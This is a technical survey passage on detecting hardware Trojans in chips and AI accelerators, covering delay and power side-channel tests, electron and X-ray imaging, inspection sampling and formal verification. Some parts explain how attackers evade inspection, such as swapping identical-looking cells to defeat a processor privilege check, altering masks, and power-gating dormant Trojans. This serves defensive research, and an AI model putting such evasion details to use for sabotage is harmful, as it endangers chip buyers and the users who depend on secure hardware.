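Delay measurements are also local, because each one depends only on the gates and wires along one path. Jin and Makris simulated a small encryption circuit with delays that varied by up to 7.5% in either direction. They applied 163 test patterns and timed 64 outputs, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they reduced the delays to three numbers, plotted the genuine chips as points in three dimensions, and drew the smallest convex boundary around them. They considered a chip suspicious if it fell well outside at least one of the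 64 boundaries.

Jin and Makris's delay test caught every chip that contained a small comparator Trojan, although the comparator took up only 0.13% of the area. It caught only 36% of the chips with a counter Trojan, which was nearly six times larger. The comparator put an extra gate directly in a signal's path, while the counter was attached to a wire and slowed its signal slightly. Where a Trojan connects therefore matters more to a delay test than its size. Jin and Makris used all 990 of their genuine chips to set the test's pass boundaries, so their experiment doesn't show how often the test would reject a good chip.

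#### Comparing units on the same die

Accelerators are better suited to testing because they contain many copies of the same circuit, which a tester can compare with each other. Copies on one die were made together and share much of their process variation, so the shared variation cancels in the comparison.

A Trojan that sits inside one of Rubin's 896 matrix units and draws 0.005% of the chip's power would shift the chip's power by only 0.001 standard deviations in a comparison with another chip. Comparing matrix units on the same die would make the Trojan easier to detect. Each unit draws at most about 0.11% of the chip's power, so the Trojan would increase its own unit's power by at least about 4.5%. If the power of genuine units on the same die varied with a standard deviation of 0.5%, this increase would be about nine standard deviations. The 0.5% is only an assumption, and the tester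 would need to run each unit separately and keep the rest of the chip quiet. The remaining error would be mostly measurement noise, which averaging reduces.

This comparison misses a Trojan copied into every unit, because the Trojan's effect cancels along with the process variation. An attacker can achieve this by altering the drawing of one matrix unit before the designer's software repeats it. Units that look identical may also differ legitimately. Two of the four units in Gorodecky's array are smaller than the others, so a tester without the netlist would have raised a false alarm. Parts such as the memory controller or the management processor may have no identical unit to compare with.

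#### Sensors, quiet chips and dormant Trojans

A designer can put the measuring instruments inside the chip. Ferraiuolo, Zhang and Tehranipoor (2012), in *Experimental Analysis of a Ring Oscillator Network for Hardware Trojan Detection*, used ring oscillators, which are loops of gates that switch back and forth at a speed set partly by the local supply voltage. A Trojan that draws current nearby lowers the voltage and slows the loop. They tested their network in a fabricated 90-nanometre chip, which is a much older generation than any current accelerator.

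Well-chosen inputs can also increase the Trojan's share. *MERS* (2016) adapts the idea behind MERO to power measurements by repeatedly making rare wires switch. A later method, MaxSense, also tries to keep the rest of the circuit still. Gohil and colleagues tested their chosen Trojans against MaxSense, counting a Trojan as detected if it changed the amount of switching by more than 10%. About 45% of random Trojans escaped detection, compared with 83% of the chosen ones. In the two processors, however, the chosen Trojans caused slightly more switching than the random ones, so choosing them didn't help the attacker there.

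An attacker can also reduce the current that a dormant Trojan draws. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan designed a Trojan that uses power gating, the ordinary technique of cutting power to an idle block, and showed that it could evade fingerprinting while dormant. They propose monitoring the chip during normal operation instead, which detects a Trojan only once it activates.

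Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, send a radio signal at the chip and record the reflection, rather than relying on the Trojan's own current. Switching inside the chip changes its electrical impedance, which changes the reflection, and extra circuitry changes the impedance even when dormant. They confirmed the method with physical measurements from outside the chip. A large accelerator would again be harder to test, because a given Trojan would change a much smaller fraction of the reflecting circuitry.

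### Where a reference chip comes from

Most of these comparisons require chips known to be clean. If a factory employee altered only a few wafers, most chips are clean and the altered ones may stand out. If someone altered the masks, every chip printed from them contains the Trojan, and comparing the chips with each other does not reveal it. Li, Davoodi and Tehranipoor point out in *A Sensor-Assisted Self-Authentication Framework for Hardware Trojan Detection* that a clean chip may not exist in this case.

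Agrawal and colleagues propose taking the reference chips apart after measuring them. This can expose altered masks, but the fingerprint is then only as trustworthy as the inspection. If the inspector misses a change in doping, the Trojan's effects will become part of the fingerprint, and every altered chip will pass. Inspecting one chip also takes months, according to Chakraborty and colleagues. Jin and Makris, whose method needs more reference chips than Agrawal's, simulated 990 of them, and nobody is likely to take apart that many data-centre GPUs.

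A second factory could make reference chips from separate masks, but differences between the two factories' transistors would affect power much more than a small Trojan would. The designer could instead predict the correct power from the layout. To reveal a Trojan that adds 0.1% to the chip's power, the prediction would have to be accurate to better than 0.1%, and it would still have to account for the individual chip's process variation.

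Several methods try to work without known-good reference chips. Nowroz and colleagues have a version that uses only measurements of the chips being tested. Looking for outliers in a batch can help detect tampering with some of the chips, but not a change to the masks, which affects every chip made from them. Comparing units on the same die can detect a mask change if the attacker altered only some of the units.

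Li and colleagues propose adding sensors to the design so that each chip can supply its own point of comparison. This removes the need for a separate reference chip, but the factory that might have added a Trojan also makes the sensors. The designer also has to include them from the start, so the method can't help a buyer whose accelerator lacks them.

### Testing a processor without its design

A buyer usually lacks the netlist that MERO and TARMAC require. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) try to work without it by using an open-source processor that runs the same instructions as the closed one. Processors that share an instruction set tend to have similar unusual internal events, such as a misaligned memory access or the end of a cache refill. A program that causes one of these events in the open-source processor may well cause it in the closed one.

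They began with mor1kx Cappuccino, an open-source processor core. They ran ordinary benchmark programs on it in simulation and noted which internal signals rarely changed or rarely took one of their values. Software traced each rare signal back through the RTL towards the instructions that affect it. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, described the corresponding event and wrote a short program to cause it. If the program failed to compile, got stuck or didn't cause the event, the system sent the model an explanation and asked it to try again.

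Hasan and colleagues then ran the finished programs on two other cores. Marocchino uses the same instruction set but organises its work differently. PicoRV32 uses another instruction set, RISC-V, so a language model had to translate the programs that contained machine-level code. For signals whose rare state occurred at most 5% of the time, the results were:

| Core and part | Rare events | Triggered |
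|---|---|---|
| Marocchino, instruction fetch | 78 | 62 (79%) |
| Marocchino, instruction decode | 21 | 21 (100%) |
| Marocchino, arithmetic | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| Marocchino, memory access | 107 | 85 (79%) |
| Marocchino, control | 86 | 74 (86%) |
| PicoRV32, whole core | 101 | 86 (85%) |

The study also considered triggers that need several events in sequence. Coverage in the Marocchino processor ranged from about 60% in the fetch stage to nearly 100% in decoding and arithmetic.

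These percentages count internal events that could form part of a trigger, not Trojans detected. To detect a Trojan, the buyer would also have to notice that the chip had done something wrong. Both targets were open-source designs that Hasan and colleagues treated as closed. They ran the designs in simulation, where they could look inside to check whether an event had occurred, which a buyer can't do with a sealed chip.

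The definition of rarity is again generous, since an event that occurs 5% of the time happens once every 20 clock cycles on average. When Hasan and colleagues collected events from the first core, they also left out signals that never changed during the benchmarks, which are arguably the ones an attacker would most like to use. The method seems useful for exercising parts of a processor that ordinary programs neglect, but it does little to help a buyer find a 64-bit trigger.

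*COVERT* deals only with CPU cores, and applying its method to a GPU would be harder. The tester would need a detailed description of the GPU's instructions and an open design similar enough to have the same unusual events. Public accelerator code such as NVDLA might be close enough to some dedicated machine-learning chips, but it is much less like a general-purpose GPU. In the Marocchino CPU core, coverage was lowest in the parts that fetch instructions and access memory, because the generated programs were too short and simple to put the caches into unusual states. A data-centre GPU has far more caches, and thousands of threads competing for them, so I expect programs borrowed from another design to miss a larger share of its rare events.

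## Imaging a chip and comparing it with its layout

A dormant Trojan may draw almost no current and never change an output, but its gates still take up space on the silicon. An inspector who photographs every cell and compares the images with the layout can therefore find the Trojan without triggering it. But buyers usually don't have the layout, and the methods that give the sharpest images tend to destroy the chip.

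### One inspection, from milling to review

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues published their images and software along with their results, so their procedure is easy to follow. A chip's transistors lie beneath all of its wiring, so the team reached them from the back. They ground away silicon with a computer-controlled mill, then dissolved more of it with the etchant choline hydroxide until the undersides of the cells showed. To check the wires as well, an inspector has to remove the metal layers one at a time, photographing each before destroying it.

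Next, a scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. The vias that connect a cell's transistors to the wires above appear as bright dots. Each image covers only a small part of the chip, so software stitches the images together. Stitching errors made these rectangular chips look slightly trapezoidal, so the software had to stretch the layout's coordinates to fit. It also had to mirror the coordinates, because a chip seen from the back is a mirror image of its layout.

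The layout gives the type and position of every cell. The software uses this information to cut the large picture into one small picture per cell and label each with the type that should be there. A working cell contains vias, so vias where the layout shows only filler suggest that somebody has added a cell. To find replaced cells, the software compares each picture with a picture of another cell with the same label. Where two types look alike, it compares only the positions of the vias.

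The method compares pictures taken from the same chip, so it needs no reference chip. An attacker could avoid detection by altering every copy of one cell type in the same way, but few such changes would leave the chip working.

Finally, a person looks at every mismatch. Many are harmless. Dust and debris alone caused 161 false alarms across the four chips that Puschner and colleagues examined.

### Forty changes in four chips

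The four chips came from progressively newer manufacturing processes, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. One group of researchers, the red team, made ten changes at random positions in each chip's layout file, adding four cells and replacing six. The unmodified chips could then stand in for altered ones, because the comparison works the same way whether the chip or the layout has changed. A second group, the blue team, had to find the differences.

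| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

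The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. The software took another two to five hours per chip. For a chip of this size, one person could review that many false alarms in a few days.

The blue team found added cells easily, so its method would probably catch a Trojan like the charge-storing one that Yang and colleagues built, which puts two extra cells into empty space. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells in the 28 nm chip. The team examined only the cells, so its images would not have revealed a wire rerouted in one of the metal layers above.

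### Cells that look the same and compute the opposite

Puschner and colleagues thought that better microscopes and software would probably improve detection. They would help if the 28 nm images were too noisy, but not if the cells themselves looked alike. Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same images to find out which was the problem.

They reduced each type of cell to a map of its vias. Single pictures contain noise, so they took 50 examples of each type, slid them over one another until as many vias as possible lined up, and kept only the vias that appeared in most of the examples. Then they laid the maps of two different types over each other. A pair of vias counted as matched if the distance between them was less than half the smallest spacing the process uses. The similarity score is

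score = matched vias / all vias

For one pair of OR gates, 12 of 16 vias matched, for a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means the two patterns are identical, so an inspector could not tell the cells apart even with a perfect image of the vias. Dorschel and colleagues scored only pairs with the same width and different functions, because a cell of another width wouldn't fit and one with the same function would do no harm.

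Most pairs of cells looked quite different. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 for the 28 nm one. But five pairs at 28 nm scored exactly 1, meaning the two cells looked identical. Four of these paired an inverter, which outputs the opposite of its input, with a buffer, which repeats its input. The fifth paired an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, with an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they agree. One pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm also looked identical, but none did at 65 nm. In all seven pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs for the same input.

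#### Breaking a privilege check

An attacker can defeat a processor's privilege check by inverting a signal. Dorschel and colleagues made complete layouts of Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor core, for the 28 nm and 65 nm processes. Part of the core checks whether a program has enough privilege for the operation it requests. In the 28 nm layout, two swaps between inverters and buffers made this check always pass. In the 65 nm layout, three swaps between XOR and XNOR gates did the same. No wires had to move, because the replacement cells connect in the same places.

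Any program on such a processor could read encryption keys or bypass the checks on its start-up software. But the Trojan has no trigger, so a test that requested something forbidden would expose it. A version that waited for a trigger would need many more swaps.

The same trick would work badly in an AI accelerator's arithmetic circuits. Swapping an inverter for a buffer in a multiply-accumulate unit would corrupt a large share of its results, and an ordinary production test would detect the errors. The swaps are more dangerous in logic that tests seldom exercise, such as the circuits that keep customers' data separate.

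#### How far the result reaches

Dorschel and colleagues used one published set of images and four cell libraries, and considered only attackers who swap cells. They did not manufacture the altered processors or check whether electrical tests would detect them. They acknowledge that other kinds of microscopy, such as Sugawara and colleagues' doping-sensitive imaging, might distinguish some of the identical-looking pairs, at a much higher cost.

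Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as processes shrink, which would matter for accelerators because they use much newer processes than 28 nm. The evidence for this trend is thin because it comes mainly from one 28 nm library. The average scores barely changed from 90 to 40 nm, and the 40 nm library had the fewest very similar pairs of all. They also mention that Liu and others examined a 55 nm library and found many similar patterns but no identical ones. An inspector would need to check the library that a particular accelerator uses.

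Their method also found all 24 replaced cells in the four chips, including the three that the blue team had missed with the original method. At 28 nm it cut the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91, but at 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because bright flaws in the images looked like vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together.

Finding all 24 random swaps is weak evidence that the method would catch a deliberate one, because an attacker who knows the method will choose one of the identical pairs. The logic tests of Gohil and colleagues showed the same gap in detection between random and chosen Trojans.

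#### Leaving the risky cells out

The designer can prevent this by telling the synthesis and layout tools not to use the nine types of cell that make up the five identical pairs. For the 28 nm Ibex layout, this increased the area by only 0.013%, the delay by 0.047% and the power by 0.022%. The factory could still put a banned cell into the chip, but the inspection would show the change because no remaining cell has the same via pattern.

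Several other 28 nm pairs scored 0.99, and the tenth most similar pair differs by only one via. These pairs remain in the design, and telling them apart still requires clear images. Dorschel and colleagues would like foundries to require that no two cells in a library share a via pattern. Either approach requires action before the chip is made, so the buyer of a finished accelerator has to rely on the designer having taken it.

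### From one square millimetre to a whole die

The largest area that Puschner and colleagues imaged was about two square millimetres, and each of Rubin's dies is about 400 times larger. A transistor on a Rubin die takes up about 4,800 square nanometres on average, including the space around it, so an image with pixels 5 nanometres wide would have roughly 190 per transistor.

For a die of 814 mm², one layer at that pixel size requires

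814 × 10^12 nm² / 25 nm² ≈ 3.3 × 10^13 pixels

At ten million pixels a second, a microscope would need about 38 days to image one layer. The image would take up 33 terabytes at one byte per pixel. Imaging 15 layers would take more than a year and a half, and halving the pixel width would make it take four times as long.

The estimate of 38 days is optimistic because it leaves out the time spent moving the sample, refocusing, overlapping the tiles and repeating bad images. Puschner and colleagues took 36 hours to image 0.96 mm² of the 28 nm chip. At that pace, one microscope would take about three and a half years to image a single layer of the larger die.

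An organisation with enough money could cut the die into pieces and share them among many microscopes, but it would still have to review the false alarms. If these grew in proportion to area, the 91 that remained at 28 nm would become about 77,000, and a reviewer spending one minute on each would need nearly 1,300 hours. A current accelerator has far more cells per square millimetre, so the number of false alarms could be higher.

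Imaging part of a die gives good evidence only against changes that appear throughout it. Although the accelerator's 896 matrix units share a design, an inspector who photographs one cannot assume that the others match, because an attacker needs to alter only one of the others.

### X-rays

X-rays can reveal the wires and transistors inside a chip without anyone removing the layers above them. In ptychography, the sharpest X-ray method, a narrow beam steps across the sample in overlapping spots, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each spot. A computer then works out which structure would produce all the patterns. Repeating the process from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

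Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and colleagues imaged part of a chip at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres (*High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, 2017). The imaging did no damage, but the team first had to damage the chip by cutting out an 11-micrometre pillar so that the beam could reach the sample from every side, according to Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution*.

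Laminography does not require cutting a pillar from the chip, because it rotates a flat sample at an angle to the beam. The instrument described in *LamNI* imaged part of a 16 nm chip this way, with a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. The scan covered a region about 40 micrometres across and took around two days. Imaging a whole 814 mm² die would take about 650,000 such scans, or about 3,500 years on one instrument. The instrument can also only reach points within a 12-by-12-millimetre square, less than a fifth of the die's area.

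Imaging finer detail takes even longer. For a thin sample, the number of X-ray photons needed to image a given volume rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution, as *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* explains. Going from 18.9 to 4 nanometres therefore takes about 500 times as many photons.

Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of 4 nanometres in 2024, on a small piece of a 7 nm commercial chip. They replaced each long exposure with several short ones and used these to correct for a slight wobble in the beam. Physics Today (2024) reports that the image took 40 hours, and that a planned upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory reduce this to one hour. Even at that speed, imaging a whole die would take far longer, because a die is millions of times larger than the piece they imaged.

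These experiments used synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a smaller laboratory instrument with a resolution of about 80 nanometres, enough to follow the thicker wires but not to examine modern transistors. *BeST* (2026) tested a new way of calculating three-dimensional images, using synchrotron scans of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller and voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 8.8 nanometres wide. The researchers still had to expose the die and thin it from the back.

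Levi and Aeppli (2022), two of the developers of X-ray laminography, make a much bolder claim in *The Naked Chip*, that "no trade secret or hardware trojan can hide" from the technique. This is plausible for extra gates and rerouted wires in a region scanned finely enough, but doubtful for altered doping, which replaces so few silicon atoms that X-rays pass through almost exactly as before. A Trojan can also go undetected in any part of the die that nobody had time to scan.

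### Infrared light and lasers

Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a camera can image a chip through its back. In *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) did this with light at a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres and a slightly modified digital camera. The chip can stay on its circuit board as long as the back of the silicon is exposed. *Open-IRIS*, Aaron Becker's undergraduate thesis at MIT, describes a low-cost, open-source version of the equipment.

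IRIS resolves details of around a micrometre. The average cell in the 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues examined covers about 0.66 square micrometres, so IRIS could not identify single cells there. It can show the size and position of larger blocks, such as memories and areas of logic.

Huang pairs these pictures with self-tests. The tests check the small details of the circuit, and the pictures rule out an extra block large enough to fake the test results. This makes good use of a cheap camera, but it assumes that faking the results takes a lot of circuitry. Becker and colleagues altered a random number generator without adding any circuitry, and it still passed its self-test in simulation.

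#### Reading the state of each transistor

Laser logic state imaging shows whether transistors are on or off. *Trojan Awakener* (Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik, 2021) applies it to FPGAs, where a Trojan can consist entirely of changes to the configuration. Such a Trojan leaves the silicon unchanged, so photographs of the chip's physical structure can't reveal it.

The inspector stops the clock, so that every transistor holds its state, and then varies the supply voltage slightly at a known frequency. This changes the concentration of charge carriers inside the transistors, which changes how they reflect light. A laser scans the chip through its back while a detector picks out the part of the reflection that varies at the chosen frequency. Transistors that are on give a different signal from those that are off, so the scan produces a map of both.

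Krachenfels and colleagues compared such a map with an earlier one, made when the design was known to be clean. They stopped the clock at the same cycle for both. They could detect a change in a single gate on FPGAs made with 28 nm and 20 nm processes. The method works without triggering the Trojan, because the varying supply voltage also affects idle transistors.

The method might also reveal altered doping in a custom-made chip, since a transistor that is permanently on would show up when it should be off. Krachenfels and colleagues discuss custom chips but experimented only on FPGAs. An inspector would need to know the correct state of each transistor, and would have to get it from the design if the masks are under suspicion.

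| Method | Finest detail | Area | Damage | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, from the back | Single vias at 28 nm | 1–2 mm² in the published test | Destroys the chip | Added and replaced cells |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm at best | Tens of micrometres across per scan | None from the scan, but samples often need cutting or thinning | Wires and transistors in three dimensions |
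| Infrared camera (IRIS) | About 1 µm | Large areas quickly | None if the back is exposed | Size and position of large blocks |
| Laser logic state imaging | A change in one gate at 20–28 nm | Many snapshots per chip | None if the back is exposed | Which transistors are on or off |

### Power wires on the back, and dies in stacks

Infrared cameras and lasers need a clear view through the back of the silicon. An accelerator's heat sink blocks that view, but it can be removed. New manufacturing processes that move the power wires to the back of the chip create a more lasting obstacle. Metal is opaque to infrared light, so a dense layer of power wires would hide most of the transistors.

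Electron microscopy could still work, because the inspector can remove the metal. But the inspector would have to photograph the power wires as an extra layer before destroying them, and grind and etch metal as well as silicon. The four chips in the published test all had plain silicon at the back, so their results are little evidence of how well this would work.

Stacked dies cause a similar problem. Infrared light can enter the outermost die, but that die's wiring hides the ones beyond it. To photograph all of Rubin's stacked memory, which may hold most of the package's transistors, an inspector would have to separate the dies without ruining them. X-rays pass through a stack, but the finest X-ray images so far come from very thin samples. The volume scanned with LamNI was about 8 micrometres deep, while a memory stack is hundreds of micrometres tall.

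Transistors are becoming harder to image. In the newest designs, the gate wraps around a silicon channel that may be only 5 nanometres thick, barely more than the best X-ray resolution. *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors* (2026) describes a way to image such channels in atomic detail, using ptychography with electrons instead of X-rays. A manufacturer can use this method to find out why a prototype transistor performs badly, but nobody could survey billions of transistors with it.

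### How many chips to inspect

Since the most informative inspections destroy the chip, an inspector can examine only a sample and must judge the other chips from it. Suppose a fraction p of a large batch contains an alteration, and the inspector picks n chips at random. Each chip is clean with probability 1 − p, so the probability that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

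If 1% of the batch is altered, then 299 chips give

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

The inspector therefore has a 95% chance of meeting an altered chip. Recognising it is a separate matter. If the inspection notices the alteration with probability d, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p·d)ⁿ

The blue team found half of the replaced cells in the 28 nm chip. If the inspector had the same chance of detecting the alteration in an altered chip (d = 0.5), the inspector would need 598 chips instead of 299. For altered doping, or for a swap between two cells with identical vias, d may be zero, so no sample would be large enough to detect the change.

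Even the smaller sample of 299 chips is impractical for a large accelerator. At 38 days per chip, imaging one layer of each would take about 31 years of microscope time, and the inspection would destroy all of these expensive chips. Rarer alterations need larger samples, and if one chip in a thousand is altered, the number rises to 2,995. If an attacker altered a single chip in a batch of 10,000, perhaps because it was going to a particular customer, a random sample of 299 would miss it 97% of the time.

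A change in the masks is much easier to find because it affects every chip, so p is 1 and one chip is enough if the inspection can recognise the change. Masks for small chips carry several copies of the design, and an attacker could alter just one, but a die as large as Rubin's takes up nearly the whole printing area, leaving room for only one copy. Manufacturers may use several sets of masks for one product, so the inspector would want a chip from each set.

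To alter only selected chips, the factory could take a few wafers and print them from a second set of masks or change their doping. An inspector could look for these chips with the fingerprinting method of Agrawal and colleagues. The few chips taken apart to check the masks would serve as the reference for the rest. The chips installed in the data centre would still have had only the electrical check and perhaps an infrared photograph, so a few swapped cells in one of them could easily go unnoticed.

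## What a specification and a proof establish about a chip's function

Matching every cell of an accelerator with its layout would not expose a mistake or a Trojan in the RTL, because the layout would contain it too. Engineers can check the design itself by formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of trial inputs. A proof can cover every input, but it establishes only the statement that engineers chose to prove about a model of the circuit.

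### Three proofs about an adder

A full adder adds three bits: a, b and a carry c from the column to its right. It outputs a sum bit s and a new carry k, and its specification is

2k + s = a + b + c

Suppose the RTL computes the carry as (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b)), and the synthesis program replaces the XOR with a simpler OR. An equivalence checker feeds both versions the same inputs and joins their outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 only if they differ. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) calls this arrangement a miter. A solver searches for an input that makes the miter output 1. XOR and OR differ only when a and b are both 1, and then the first term already makes the carry 1. No input makes the miter output 1, so the two versions are equivalent.

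A full adder has only eight possible inputs, which can be checked by hand. Two 32-bit numbers have 2^64 combinations, so the solver uses the circuit's structure to rule out large groups at once. This works well for adders but often fails for multipliers. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* avoids the problem in a circuit that multiplies and then adds. The two versions being compared contain the same multiplier, so the proof can compare only the logic around it.

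Model checking can verify circuits that store data between clock cycles. For example, a serial adder uses one full adder to add two 8-bit numbers one column at a time. It stores the carry in a register and the column number in a three-bit counter, which gives 16 possible states. The carry must be 0 whenever the counter is 0, or the next sum will start with a leftover carry. The model checker starts at the reset state, adds every state that any input could lead to in one clock cycle, and repeats until it finds no new ones. In a correct design, it finds 15 states, all except the one where the counter is 0 and the carry is 1.

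If the designer forgot to clear the carry, the checker reports steps that lead to the forbidden state, such as adding 255 and 1. If the circuit then added 2 and 2, it would get 5. Equivalence checking would not reveal this mistake, because the RTL and the netlist both contain it.

Each one-bit register doubles the number of possible states, so 100 registers give about 10^30 states. Model checkers therefore describe sets of states with formulas instead of listing each state, and engineers divide the design into parts. *Formal that "Floats" High* (2025) compares a floating-point adder with a reference design one stage at a time.

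A theorem prover can establish a result for adders of every width. Let A and B be two n-bit numbers, S the n-bit sum, c₀ the carry going in and cₙ the carry coming out. The claim is

S + 2ⁿ·cₙ = A + B + c₀

Now attach one more full adder on the left, with inputs aₙ and bₙ. Its own specification is

sₙ + 2·cₙ₊₁ = aₙ + bₙ + cₙ

Multiplying this by 2ⁿ and adding it to the claim puts 2ⁿ·cₙ on both sides, where it cancels:

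(S + 2ⁿ·sₙ) + 2ⁿ⁺¹·cₙ₊₁ = (A + 2ⁿ·aₙ) + (B + 2ⁿ·bₙ) + c₀

This is the same claim for n + 1 bits. It holds for one bit, so it holds for every width.

| Method | What it proves about the adder | Model of the circuit | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence checking | Two versions give the same carry | Gates that settle at 0 or 1 | The first version is right |
| Model checking | The carry is clear whenever a sum begins | Registers that change once per clock cycle, starting from reset | The circuit changes state only as its logic dictates |
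| Theorem proving | A chain of full adders of any width adds correctly | One equation for each full adder | The circuit is such a chain |

All three proofs assume that each gate does what the cell library's model describes and that signals settle before registers store them. Designers check the second assumption separately, through timing and signal-integrity analysis. The proofs also assume that the software that checks them is correct.

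### Intel's execution units

These methods work on commercial designs. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel verified the execution cluster, the part of the processor core that does arithmetic, calculates memory addresses and resolves jumps. The cluster handles over 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which a processor breaks each instruction. Intel had mostly used proof to supplement simulation on earlier processors, but for this cluster it made proof the main method and dropped most of the simulation. The work took about 20 person-years, with a team about as large as a typical testing team.

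Simulation could never have tested every input that the proof covers. An instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs. The simulated chip ran at two or three clock cycles a second, so all the simulation before manufacture amounted to at most a few minutes of a real processor's running time.

Kaivola and colleagues used symbolic simulation, which runs the circuit with symbols in place of numbers so that one run covers many inputs. For each microinstruction they proved a statement of this form:

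conditions hold ⇒ result written back = specified result for those inputs

The team separately proved the conditions on the cluster's internal state, using about 800 facts that always hold inside the cluster. It needed so many partly because the chip stops many of its clocks to save power. Other conditions concern signals from the rest of the processor, and the team turned these into automatic checks that ran during simulations of the whole chip. The checks exposed many assumptions that needed correcting.

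Three bugs still reached the silicon, the fewest of any cluster in the processor. One got through because the specification treated a signal as a "don't-care", meaning any value was acceptable, when its value mattered. Another was in logic the team had not yet verified. The third was in a protocol between two clusters. The execution cluster followed the protocol, but the protocol gave the wrong result.

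Whole-chip testing caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed. In one case, the RTL and the specification matched because both had inherited the same outdated behaviour from an earlier project. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five missed bugs to wrong specifications, two to unfinished work, and none to a failure of the proof method.

The proofs cover the RTL of one cluster, excluding memory and caches, and Kaivola and colleagues note that a real circuit may behave differently from its logical description. The proofs also establish only that results are correct, not that the cluster leaks no data. Bar Kama and Kaivola later used symbolic simulation to look for data leaks in the same kind of cluster and found previously unknown ones. By then, according to their paper *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), comprehensive formal verification of these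 units had been standard at Intel for two decades.

### Proofs about accelerators

Published proofs about accelerators are newer and cover much smaller pieces of hardware. *TensorLift* (2026) describes a tool that reads an accelerator's RTL and produces a short mathematical description of what each instruction does. For Gemmini, an open-source accelerator, a solver confirmed the description of the multiply-accumulate core for all 2^60 input combinations. Gorodecky's exhaustive simulation of a smaller unit covered 2^24 combinations.

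But the tool derives its description from the RTL, so the proof shows that the description is accurate, not that the RTL is right. If the RTL gave a wrong answer for one weight, an accurate description would include that wrong answer. Exposing such errors requires an independent specification. For a second open-source accelerator, VTA, the extracted descriptions agreed with the published manual, which was not an input to the tool.

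An "equivalence" check is not always a proof. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI agent designed a small circuit for multiplying matrices, and the "RTL equivalence" check consisted of simulating the circuit on 18 random blocks of data and a few extreme cases. The circuit works only if each block of weights takes exactly eight clock cycles to load. The test program always loaded weights in eight cycles, so the check didn't cover any other timing.

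AI tools are also starting to help with verification. Hasan and colleagues survey language models that identify what needs protecting in a design, suggest attacks, and write tests and formal properties. They warn that a generated property is useful only if it compiles, runs and meaningfully constrains the design. A property such as "the output is either 0 or 1" is easy to prove but doesn't rule out any behavior.

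Their own case study of NVDLA shows where such tools can help. A language model produced the threat description and test plan that revealed unauthorized requests passing through the configuration block. Each request has 50 bits, which hold an address, data and two control bits but not the sender's privilege level, so the block cannot check whether the sender is authorized. A proof that the block delivers every request to the right address would still have succeeded, because it includes no rule against unauthorized requests. The language model helped by suggesting a missing rule, which simulation then showed the block violated.

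### Behaviour that the specification permits

Most specifications list what a circuit must do but seldom add that it must do nothing else. Suppose the serial adder's specification requires the correct sum whenever a "done" signal is 1. A Trojan could output a secret key whenever "done" is 0 and the adder would still satisfy the specification, so a proof of the design would be valid even with the Trojan in it.

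Designers may leave some of a circuit's outputs unspecified so that a synthesis program can choose them to make the circuit smaller. An attacker can also exploit this freedom. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (Dai and Yavuz, 2021) gives the example of an audio-compression circuit that stores its current step in a three-bit register. In normal operation the register holds only the values 0 to 5, but an attacker who physically disturbs the chip might force it to hold 6 or 7, and a Trojan could be built to activate on one of those values.

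A model checker that starts from reset would never reach such a Trojan, because no sequence of inputs leads there. Dai and Yavuz therefore first find all the states the circuit can reach, then look for transitions from unreachable states back into reachable ones and test whether the circuit behaves differently afterwards. They search the netlist because synthesis can create transitions that the RTL doesn't have. They report no false alarms on their benchmarks, which are small public designs. The method needs no specification, but it finds only this kind of Trojan.

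#### What a completeness check adds

A completeness check looks for gaps in the specification. A solver considers any two circuits that satisfy every rule, gives them the same inputs, and searches for a case in which their outputs differ. If it finds one, the rules don't determine that output. For the serial adder, it would find that the rules allow any output while "done" is 0. The designer could then add a rule that the output must be 0 at those times, and run the check again.

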